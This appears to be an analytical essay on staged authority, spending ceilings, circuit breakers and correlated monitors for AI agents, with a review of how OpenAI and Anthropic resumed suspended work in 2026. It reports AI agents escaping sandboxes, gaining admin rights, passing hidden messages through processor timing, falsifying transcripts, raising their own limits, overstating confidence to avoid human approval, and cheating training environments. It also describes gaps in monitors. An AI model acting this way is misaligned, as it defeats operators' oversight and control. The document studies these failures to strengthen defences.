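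The score did just as well after Zabolotnii tuned it knowing the results. He proves that, for yes-or-no signals, the two rules always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one signal is then enough to cause a refusal, so a good result can't offset a bad one.

Both rules did much worse on new cases. An AI model from another company wrote 124 of them without seeing the checks, and 79 contained a fault. The mandatory checks and the tuned score allowed the same 35 faulty cases. Zabolotnii attributes 19 of these misses to the test setup, deliberate exceptions, or faults outside the checks' purpose. That leaves 16 misses out of 62 (26%), which occurred because no check detected the fault.

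The cases are invented, so the 26% doesn't predict how often real agents would get through. Outsiders also can't rerun the main test, because the checks are private. An earlier version reported 280 cases, most of which turned out to be near-copies, and Zabolotnii rebuilt the set. The comparison is still useful because it separates how a system combines its checks from what those checks can detect.

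The shop should require the agent to pass every criterion separately and should count missing data as a failure. It also needs a way to find errors that nobody has listed, such as having staff examine 300 randomly chosen refunds from start to finish. If they find nothing wrong, errors that a careful person would notice probably affect fewer than 1% of refunds.

### Earned authority and fixed ceilings

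Letting an agent earn its permissions is useful because operators don't know in advance which tasks it will handle well, and a person who has to approve everything will eventually stop reading the requests. In *The Digital Apprentice*, an agent first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then submits drafts for approval and finally works alone under monitoring. Promotion depends partly on how often people had to correct the agent's work, and a person must also authorise the promotion.

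Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that such evidence can't replace a fixed limit. Applied to staged permissions, their argument runs as follows:

1. Much of the evidence for promotion, such as passed tests and low error rates, comes from the agent's own behaviour.
2. An agent under an attacker's influence can produce the same evidence by behaving well until operators trust it.
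3. If good evidence is enough for promotion at every stage, this agent can work its way from the first stage to the last.
4. Its worst-case loss therefore depends on the last stage it can reach in this way, even while it is still in the first.
5. Operators who want a lower worst-case loss need a limit that no evidence from the agent can raise.

Zhang and Zhang call this limit a ceiling, and the user sets it when granting authority. The agent's active permissions are always those in both the current proposal and the ceiling. Operators can reduce permissions freely and extend them when evidence supports it, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't cause an effect outside the ceiling, assuming that a monitor beyond the agent's control checks every action and never underestimates its effects. The refund agent that raised its own approval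 limit by editing a settings file would violate that assumption.

The second premise is weak for the refund agent's original fault, which was a mistake about timeouts. An agent that makes this mistake will also make it in a test, so the test is good evidence about the repair. The premise is much stronger for an agent that reads messages from strangers or can recognise when it is being tested.

Evidence can be misleading even without an attacker. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that report their confidence before acting and earn more reward when they act without asking. Suppose an agent has an 85% chance of success and needs to report 90% to avoid human approval. Under a common scoring rule that penalises the squared error, exaggerating adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to its expected penalty and earns it the full reward for acting alone. Lovén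 and colleagues prove that such agents will exaggerate whenever the reward outweighs the penalty, and their experiments with three families of models support this result. It applies only if training rewarded autonomy, but operators may not know whether it did, so they should leave an agent's stated confidence out of promotion criteria.

The third premise fails if promotion also requires something the agent can't produce. Zhang and Zhang's examples include an independent evaluation, a person's signature and a minimum waiting time. A waiting time works because good behaviour can't shorten it. A signature is less reliable because, although the agent can't forge it, the agent's clean record may be the person's only reason for signing. For a signature to add much protection, the person should examine something other than past behaviour, such as whether the gateway would block an attempted second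 payment.

Earned authority and a fixed ceiling can work together because they limit different losses. Good evidence lowers the expected loss, since operators give more work to agents that make fewer errors, and the ceiling limits the worst-case loss if that evidence is wrong. Zhang and Zhang accept this division. Even if an agent faked its whole record, its permissions would rise only to a level the user had already accepted.

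However, a ceiling can block useful work. If the shop can't afford to lose more than $20,000 in a day, it has to cap the agent's daily payments at that amount, which covers about 400 refunds. Staff must then handle the other 1,600 a day, even after years of clean work by the agent. A higher ceiling would let the agent do more but would protect the shop less. Zhang and Zhang leave this choice to the user, and they haven't measured how often their scheme would interrupt useful work.

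They also warn that an agent's permissions tend to rise to the maximum and stay there, because old evidence remains in the record. They suggest removing permissions that the agent hasn't used recently. This reduces the harm an ordinary mistake can do, but it doesn't lower the worst-case loss, because the agent can earn the permissions back by behaving as it did before.

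## Combining the mechanisms in one plan

Each mechanism leaves gaps that another can cover. For example, the daily cap would let the original double payments through, but a breaker that counts them would stop them. The table combines the mechanisms into a plan for the refund agent. An error is either a double payment, including one that the gateway blocks, or a customer the agent leaves unpaid.

| Stage | Scope | Daily cap | Trigger | Promotion criterion | Loss on a bad day |
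|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Read orders and propose refunds | $0 | Any proposal other than a refund, such as deleting an account | 300 simulated timeouts where the payment went through and 300 where it didn't, all handled correctly | $0 |
| 5% of refunds | Pay refunds, at first without retries | $6,000 | One error | 3,000 refunds without an error, then 300 withheld confirmations without an error | $500 |
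| 25% of refunds | No change | $30,000 | A fourth error | At most three errors in 7,750 refunds | $2,500 |
| 100% of refunds | No change | $120,000 | Three errors in 24 hours | None, but any change to the agent reopens the earlier ones | $10,000 |

The last column shows the expected loss if the repair has failed completely, 10% of payment requests time out, and neither the breaker nor the gateway's per-order limit stops the duplicates. The daily cap is the most the shop can lose in one day. At the 25% stage, the cap is $30,000, as much as the shop lost in the original incident.

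A failure at the 25% stage would cost the shop much less if every control worked. The agent sends a payment, gets no answer and tries to pay again. The gateway has already reserved the money for that request, so it blocks the second payment and records an error. The fourth error comes after about 40 refunds, or two hours, and the breaker then withdraws the agent's permission to pay. Staff take over the queue and check the unfinished payments against the provider's records. The shop loses no money to double payments, but it can't use the agent until engineers have repaired it.

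### Widening one dimension at a time

Between the 5% and 25% stages, the shop raises only the agent's share of the work and the spending cap, which has to rise because 500 refunds a day would exceed $6,000. The cap stays 20% above normal spending, and the agent gets no new tools or model. The 5% stage has two parts, also to limit how much changes at once. The agent first pays refunds while staff handle every timeout, and it regains permission to retry only after 3,000 clean refunds.

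As in a canary, changing two things at once would make it hard to tell which one had caused an error. It would also multiply the possible losses. Suppose that on moving to 25% the shop also let the agent handle more expensive goods, raising the average refund from $50 to $200. On a bad day the agent would then make 50 double payments of $200 each, which would cost $10,000, as much as a bad day at full volume under the original plan.

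Some changes widen one dimension and narrow another. For instance, the shop might raise the agent's share to 25% but have a person approve each payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) counts one set of permissions as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any dimension. By that definition, the new permissions are neither narrower nor wider than the old ones. The shop should still require evidence for the larger share, because the added approval helps only if the reviewer reads the requests.

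Bilal and colleagues propose a ladder for agents that run networks and cloud services, organised by kind of action instead of share of work. An agent searches and summarises on the lowest rung and diagnoses faults on the next. It drafts changes and carries out a limited set of them on the third rung, and acts continuously by itself within narrow bounds on the top one. Each rung has required evidence, checks that the agent can't bypass, budgets, and duties for rollout and rollback.

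The refund plan climbs this ladder very quickly, because even at 5% the agent pays without asking anyone, which puts it near the top rung. Of the 13 working systems that Bilal and colleagues examined, one was on the lowest rung, seven were on the second and five on the third. None had been shown to operate on the top rung with independent checks, and none had a rollback that outsiders had assessed. Companies often don't publish such systems, so this gap in the public evidence doesn't prove that they fail. It is still a good reason for the shop to have a person approve the first few hundred payments, which would add the rung the plan skips.

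Bilal and colleagues also advise reducing autonomy when tests cover little of what a change affects. If the shop's tests cover full refunds but hardly any partial ones, staff should keep handling partial refunds at every stage.

### Where the agent goes after a failure

Sending the agent back to shadow mode after every failure would make the plan almost useless. Repeating the stages takes 79 days: three in shadow mode at 200 simulated timeouts a day, 30 in each of the two parts of the 5% stage, and 16 in the 25% stage. An agent with an error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of what the shop accepts, would make an error about every five days at full volume, and would then spend at least 79 days being tested again.

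The agent should instead return to the last stage whose evidence still holds.

| What happened | What the agent loses |
|---|---|
| An outage at the payment service tripped the breaker | Nothing, once the service works again |
| The agent tried to pay twice after a timeout | Permission to retry, until it passes the timeout tests again |
| Errors appeared only after the move to 25% | The larger share, while engineers look for shared data |
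| The agent used a credential it had found, or altered a log | Everything except shadow mode |

The last case is different because the earlier evidence came from records the agent may have changed or limits it may have bypassed.

Shajari proposes a way to work out which evidence still holds. Operators record the evidence behind each permission, and check separately whether it is valid and whether it applies to current conditions. If the shop switches to a new payment provider, the record of 300 clean timeouts is still accurate, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the new provider's timeouts. The evidence that the agent reads orders correctly is unaffected. Shajari tested the method only on a simulated trading system, and the tests show that the program follows its rules but not that it prevents harm.

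*The Digital Apprentice* distinguishes three reasons measured quality can drop: the agent got worse, people changed how they work, or operators changed the measure. If the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the agent's instructions, the agent will start to disagree with staff. It needs the new policy, which a month in shadow mode wouldn't provide.

The result can also differ by kind of task. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that records a separate level of autonomy for each class of work. After three months it revises the level for routine library updates, which have run without incident, but keeps close human review of changes to the login code.

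### Common-cause failure

Multiplying the failure rates of the plan's safeguards gives the chance that they all fail only if they fail independently. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of failures will both miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same failures, in which case the second adds nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one in 10 billion cases if they are independent, and in one in ten if they always fail together.

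Most real cases lie in between. If each safeguard misses a share *p* of failures and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

Share that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.21, both miss 2.9%, almost three times the figure for independent safeguards.

The value of 0.21 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often language models that grade other systems' work make the same mistakes. Ten such judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The result can never exceed 1/*r*, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. An operator who adds a third and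 fourth AI monitor may therefore gain very little.

Engineers and the nuclear agency IAEA use the term "common-cause failure" when several components fail from a shared root cause. At the Salem nuclear plant in the United States, two electrical breakers were each supposed to shut down the reactor automatically. On 22 February 1983, both failed to open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, and investigators then looked at why the operators had intervened but missed the failed breakers, according to the US regulator, the NRC. Three days later both breakers failed again, and operators took 25 seconds to start a manual shutdown.

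The same part had jammed in both breakers, and the NRC's *Issue 75* attributes this to wear from improper maintenance. The second breaker gave no protection against maintenance that damaged both. The first failure went unnoticed because the manual shutdown had worked, and the plant's owner discovered it only on 26 February, when it reread the computer log after questions from the NRC. The shop could make the same mistake if staff found a double payment in the morning check, reclaimed the $50 and never asked why the gateway and the breaker had both missed it.

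The refund plan has shared dependencies of its own.

| What the safeguards share | What can fail together | A more independent safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway | Scope, all the caps and the breaker | A bank account that holds only one day's refunds |
| The payment provider's records | The breaker's count, the morning check and the promotion evidence | The bank statement |
| The credential store | The limits and the monitoring, if one password can change both | Separate administrators and passwords |
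| The model | The agent and the model that reviews it | A program that compares payments with approved requests |
| The engineers | The repair and the tests of the repair | Tests written by someone else |

The gateway is the most serious of these. If it fails at the 5% stage, the agent can reach all $150,000 in the refund account. If the shop instead moves $6,000 into a separate account each morning, the bank enforces the daily cap even if the gateway fails.

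A shared service can also become a target. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used Artifactory, an internal store for software packages, before they broke into Hugging Face. They left each other messages in it, gained administrator rights over it and used it to get around the controls on outgoing connections. Raftari concludes that extra layers of protection add little when several depend on the same service or credential.

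Using a different model as the monitor helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. But they also coincide more among accurate models, so two good models from different developers may still share many mistakes. Even a different kind of automated judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model, though it covered only two specialised models and couldn't determine why the errors matched.

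The shop can measure the overlap directly by planting 100 known faults in a test system and noting which safeguards miss each one. Two safeguards that each miss ten faults would share about one miss if their failures were independent. If they share eight, the shop should count them as little better than one safeguard.

### What staging costs

While the agent goes through the plan, staff handle about 144,000 refunds that it could have handled. If each refund takes three minutes and staff time costs $20 an hour, this work costs $144,000, almost five times the loss in the original incident.

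Most of the cost comes from the 5% stage. If the shop skipped it and ran the same tests at 25%, with 50 withheld confirmations a day, the tests would take 12 days instead of 60, saving about $96,000 in staff time. The worst-case daily loss would rise from $6,000 to $30,000. The slower plan would be worth its extra cost only if the shop expected about four or more days with worst-case losses.

On these figures, the risk from the known fault doesn't justify 60 days at 5%, especially when the gateway already blocks most double payments. The slower plan makes more sense if serious faults could go undetected for weeks or if the shop couldn't survive a $30,000 loss. A shop that checks every payment the next morning could reasonably move faster.

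People are also more tempted to abandon an expensive plan. Dung and Mai call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax" and argue that the higher it is, the stronger the incentive to proceed without the safety measures. A manager with a growing backlog may well skip the last two weeks of a stage that has produced no errors. To make that choice visible, the shop can require whoever shortens a stage to record how large a loss the shorter stage can't rule out. For example, promoting the agent after 1,000 clean refunds instead of 3,000 means accepting a possible loss of $299 a day at full volume instead of $100.

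Stages can also be too short to provide enough evidence. A week at 5% brings only about seven timeouts, and even if the agent handles all seven correctly, it could still be paying twice after one in three timeouts. Malik requires good performance over a minimum period before each promotion, which also gives slow effects such as customer complaints time to appear.

Reviewers may also start approving by habit as a stage goes on, so a low correction rate doesn't prove that the agent is competent. *The Digital Apprentice* recommends planting test cases to check whether reviewers still catch errors. The shop could add wrong refunds to the review queue and have the harness cancel any that the reviewer approves. A reviewer who catches 29 out of 29 probably misses fewer than 10% of wrong refunds. *Making Agents More Consistent* also tracks how long reviewers take, whether they open the evidence and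 how often they reject a change. If they approve in seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for three months, its system no longer admits changes of that kind without supervision.

### Who may promote and who may demote

A person should decide on every promotion, because each one increases what the shop can lose. Moving from 25% to 100% raises the worst-case loss from $30,000 to $120,000 a day, so the person deciding should have authority over that much money. The engineers who made the repair can supply the evidence, but someone else should check it.

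Raftari proposes that a named person or role approve the agent's scope, know how staff will observe its actions, have a practical way to stop it, and accept responsibility for investigating any harm. Raftari has not yet tested this scheme, but it would at least reveal when the person who signed the approval has no way to stop the agent.

Before promoting the agent, the shop also has to confirm that it can still roll back. *Making Agents More Consistent* blocks a promotion if the version that would take over after a rollback fails a test run. The refund agent's fallback is mostly human staff. If the shop reassigns them once the agent reaches full volume, cutting the agent back to 25% of that volume would leave 1,500 customers a day waiting.

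Demoting an agent should need no approval. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, lets any team member reduce an agent's autonomy without formal permission. One accepted reason is that the team no longer has time to check the agent's work, even if nobody has found an error.

The costs justify the difference. If an employee wrongly returns the agent from 100% to 25% for a day, staff handle 1,500 more refunds, which costs about $1,500. If the employee waits for a manager's approval and the fault is real, the shop could lose $10,000 that day from the known fault alone. Demotion is therefore worthwhile if the alarm has at least a 15% chance of being right, and often nobody can judge that chance until engineers have investigated. This assumes that staff are available to take over the work, and that only the person responsible for promotions can reverse the demotion.

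A demotion also has to apply to work the agent has already submitted, such as refunds waiting for the shop's nightly payment program. Shajari gives each set of permissions a version number and attaches it to every approved action. If a trading agent queues an order under version 41 and loses part of its authority before the order goes out, the current version becomes 42 and the gateway rejects the old order. The payment program could likewise reject refunds approved under an old version.

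## How OpenAI and Anthropic resumed suspended work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their own work in 2026 and resumed it in stages. Their cases are messier than the refund agent's because much of the suspended work was training and testing, so the models kept changing, and because neither company has published numerical promotion criteria.

| Company and time | What it suspended | How the work returned |
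|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Employees' use of a long-running model | Limited access, after new tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI, July and August | Runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and some training | A restricted path for executing code, then one workload at a time |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training in a more tightly sealed offline environment |
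| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | Flagged environments came back once someone had fixed them |
| Anthropic, from the end of July | Hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Most returned under new conditions, but some environments stayed closed |

### OpenAI's long-running model

The first model OpenAI brought back in 2026 was the one that had broken out of its sandbox to post its work on GitHub. OpenAI noticed the behaviour because it was monitoring the model, which a limited group of employees had been using. It paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It then added the monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, ran the replay test and restored limited access.

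By 20 July, when OpenAI published its account, the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time. This is more reassuring the more the model was used, but OpenAI doesn't say how much it did in those weeks. By the rule of three, 300 clean sessions would be consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 100 sessions, and 30,000 with a rate as high as one in 10,000.

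OpenAI describes the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it has kept tuning them to interrupt users less. Each adjustment lets the model do more before the monitor intervenes, which amounts to a small increase in its permissions, but OpenAI doesn't say what evidence it requires before making one.

The pause could not undo the GitHub post. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the model's method. In this case the leak mostly helped other researchers. Six later record entries cite the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

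### Returning one workload at a time

Restoring one model carefully did not make work that nobody had suspended any safer. In July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face. The evaluations were running without OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors.

OpenAI responded by stopping every run on its research computers in which one of its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code. It then reviewed research jobs, such as training runs and evaluations, one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others had to wait for changes.

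Work resumed by scope, starting with actions whose effects should stay local. OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment research, which includes work on making models behave as intended, to the new environments first. That order is based more on usefulness than on risk. It makes sense if the research makes resuming other work later safer, although some of the research involves models that misbehave on purpose.

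OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. As of 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it did smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

A smaller training run resembles a canary, except that it tests a different system from the larger run that follows. The refund agent is the same agent whether it handles 5% of the work or all of it, but a larger training run can produce a model with abilities that the smaller ones lacked. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that new complexity emerges at each level of capability and makes rigorous safety arguments harder than in aviation or nuclear power.

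The Hugging Face breach was only one reason for the August measures. OpenAI had also found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach, according to Fortune. The two-week pause was therefore partly a precaution about a future model.

### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI wrote in August that it had designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not, by itself, open a way to the internet. It was still putting its new security requirements into practice. A month later, a single misconfiguration was apparently enough to let a research model in training reach the internet. The model had got stuck on a search task and used a badly configured DNS server to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su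 IA con acceso a internet* (2026). The monitors caught it within 15 minutes, but staff took more than two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then kept training and evaluation of its most capable models suspended until 1 October, 11 days after the escape.

Some reports give the wrong date for the escape. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated story, gives 2 September, which would make the pause look about a month long. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September, as does TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's incident report within days of the event. The "2" is probably a typo for "20".

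OpenAI says in its statement that it had already removed live internet access from training and built an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages in which models can practise browsing, but that the model found a way out of it. By this account, headlines in October were wrong to present training without internet access as a new restriction. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen a barrier that had already failed once.

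OpenAI spent part of the pause attacking its own systems, a practice known as red-teaming. It told teams of agents, some running its strongest hacking models, to try to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, or contact agents isolated from them. The agents combined several software flaws to break out of their virtual machines, the simulated computers that separate them from the real computers. They also passed messages to each other by timing how long the processor took to fetch stored data, a method that needs neither a network nor a shared file.

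Some of the weaknesses came from exceptions OpenAI had made after July. It had cut most of its research computers' connections to the internet but kept a few for logging, performance measurements and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. Operators who narrow an agent's scope tend to make the same exceptions, because logging and login services seem to be part of the safeguards rather than something an agent could use.

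### What OpenAI knew when it resumed

OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are hard to use or that a monitor would notice. A monitor did notice the September escape, but the run continued for hours after the alert.

The number of new flaws also fell considerably during the campaign, according to Infobae. A falling count is a good sign, since early searches usually find the easiest flaws, but it can also mean that the agents had no new approaches to try. OpenAI warns that more capable models may find weaknesses it doesn't know about. It hasn't said how low the count had to fall before training could resume, so outsiders can't tell whether the result met a criterion fixed in advance or just looked good enough after 11 days.

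Now that the pause has ended, OpenAI's agents in training can use browsers, other computer tools and coding environments, but only inside an environment with no live connection. They can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI has also reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the ban will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but that OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards. Without a criterion for lifting it, the ban could last much longer than necessary or end as soon as it becomes inconvenient. For now it hinders OpenAI relatively little, because the company says that training and most evaluations don't need the live internet.

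### Why the smaller harm can't be credited to staging

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In September, after a staged return, a model sent a chatbot some questions. Too much else had changed to conclude that the staged return reduced the harm.

The July agents were taking part in hacking evaluations without their usual safeguards, so their task rewarded breaking into things. The September model was doing a search task that required only an answer. It was a different model in a different environment, and the faulty DNS server gave it only limited internet access. Even without the new controls, the September escape might well have done less damage than the July one. To separate the effect of the controls from these other differences, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without them.

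The monitoring deserves some credit, because it was on in September and off for the July evaluations, but it only raised an alert. Apart from the narrowness of the connection, OpenAI has not reported anything comparable to a spending cap that limited what the model could do before staff stopped the run. The harm stayed small largely because of what the model happened to be trying to do.

The escape shows that the August repair was incomplete, not that staging is useless. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI apparently reached the same conclusion, since it stopped and searched for more weaknesses instead of correcting one DNS setting and carrying on.

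### OpenAI's standing rules for later returns

OpenAI has since begun to turn these improvised decisions into rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September while the pause continued, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and its guidelines an early version.

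The guidelines respond to several of the year's failures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, which would have prevented the falsified records METR found after the Hugging Face breach. Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a rate that blocks further progress. An urgent alert should call a person and automatically pause the run, which would prevent a repeat of the confusion of 20 September if the pause works. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply when employees or customers use the finished model.

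Raj reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The requirement came with Control Room, the central stop system.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the idea to three stages of a model's development and release: research in sandboxes, deployment to OpenAI's employees, and deployment to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it advances. The red-teaming that began during the September pause is now part of the evidence for deciding whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead.

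IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) explains that when a model moves from research to internal deployment, employees can give it access to more of the internet, to Slack, and to OpenAI's code and internal systems. At this stage OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on live monitoring. Training in an offline world has much the same weakness as shadow mode, because a stored web page doesn't react as a live website would. A model's first months with employees may therefore be its first real test on the live internet. OpenAI would have good reason to begin that stage with few users and few connections, as it did with the long-running model.

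In a later post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and making the first threshold mainly about whether people can still monitor the model.

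Altman and Brockman mention that the September pause was a competitive disadvantage. A company that pauses alone loses time to its rivals, which gives it a reason to set easy conditions for resuming work. Common thresholds would weaken that incentive if every major developer accepted them and somebody checked compliance. So far such thresholds are only a proposal, and each company still decides for itself when to resume.

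### Anthropic's April freeze

Anthropic's first suspension of 2026 concerned training environments and didn't follow an incident in which an agent harmed someone. A training environment gives a model tasks and scores its attempts. If a model can earn a high score without doing the task, training rewards it for cheating.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software while the environments' owners tested and repaired their work. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or loopholes that allowed cheating, and reinstated them only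 after they were fixed. Every repaired environment also needed a new certification before it could enter another training run.

Anthropic returned environments to use individually, so sound ones didn't have to wait for faulty ones. The freeze also gave reviewers a fixed set of environments to examine. Operators keep an agent unchanged during a canary release for the same reason.

The weak point was human review of the automated system's flags. Anthropic admits that reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. It doesn't say how often this happened. If reviewers dismissed one correct flag in ten, ten of every 100 faulty environments the system caught would stay in use, along with any it missed. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also test its reviewers with planted faults.

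An Anthropic experiment suggests that these mistakes matter. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in, or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' simulated systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's ordinary models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. The result supports keeping faulty environments out until someone fixes them. It can't show how much damage a single wrongly dismissed flag does, because Anthropic trained the model on all the faulty environments together.

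Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside companies.

### Anthropic's return after the July disclosures

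The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July came from that neglected area. Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations in an outside partner's environment. Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also closed its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

The public learned of these pauses late. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic meant that it had no need to halt training more broadly, but Axios' readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic had paused nothing.

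By 31 August, Anthropic had restored different kinds of work under different conditions. It resumed internal hacking evaluations with a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to escape the test environment or for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either one, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the call immediately suits hacking evaluations much better than alerting someone within 30 minutes.

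Most reinforcement learning also resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others until Anthropic had an improved classifier. Anthropic had to adapt the classifier for training because a model that receives less reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour.

External evaluations resumed once Anthropic had a set of practices for its partners:

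- The sandbox has no internet connection by default, and the partner checks this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, so that the partner can find weaknesses.
- The partner confirms that the task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task often look for ways around it.
- The prompt forbids internet access instead of claiming that there is none.
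- A live monitor that knows the permitted scope ends the exercise if the model leaves it.

The fourth practice comes directly from the incidents, in which the models had been told they were offline when they weren't. A model that is wrongly told it is offline has a reason to treat real systems as simulated, whereas an instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured. Anthropic allows exceptions for evaluations that need the internet. It asked its partners to commit to the practices but hasn't explained how it will check that they follow them, which matters because the original fault was in a partner's environment.

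Anthropic restarted this work before it fully understood what had gone wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its later assessment, it withdrew some of its claims about what the models had believed and concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It could not find a single root cause. It also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as serious as the four it already knew about.

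Newer models still show the problem. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the rate on real systems could be quite different. Even so, a fix that may leave a 30% failure rate does not justify giving these models internet access in a hacking exercise, so resuming this work depends almost entirely on the sandbox and the monitors.

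In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A different monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. This was a common-cause failure, since the agent and its monitor both relied on the same mistaken argument.

Anthropic has since gone further and stopped giving its most capable models internet access in training, a permission OpenAI also withholds. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, dates Anthropic's change to about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement of 23 October.

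### What outsiders have been able to check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the two companies. They decided which incidents to describe, how to rate their severity and when to publish. They also published damaging details that nobody could have forced them to disclose, such as the dismissed flags and the failed automatic stop. That makes their accounts worth taking seriously, but readers can't tell what the companies left out.

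METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, in the most detailed outside check of the company's safeguards. The researchers could see code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for coding agents to exceed their intended permissions.

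METR also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the work done by OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If the refund agent's monitor had the same gap at full volume, 120 to 500 refunds a day would go unmonitored.

These findings describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI had published its account of the long-running model's return on 20 July, and its statement that it had observed no serious circumvention depended on its monitoring. The statement may well be true, but it is weaker evidence than it first appeared, because the reviewers showed that agents could have avoided monitoring, though they did not show that any had.

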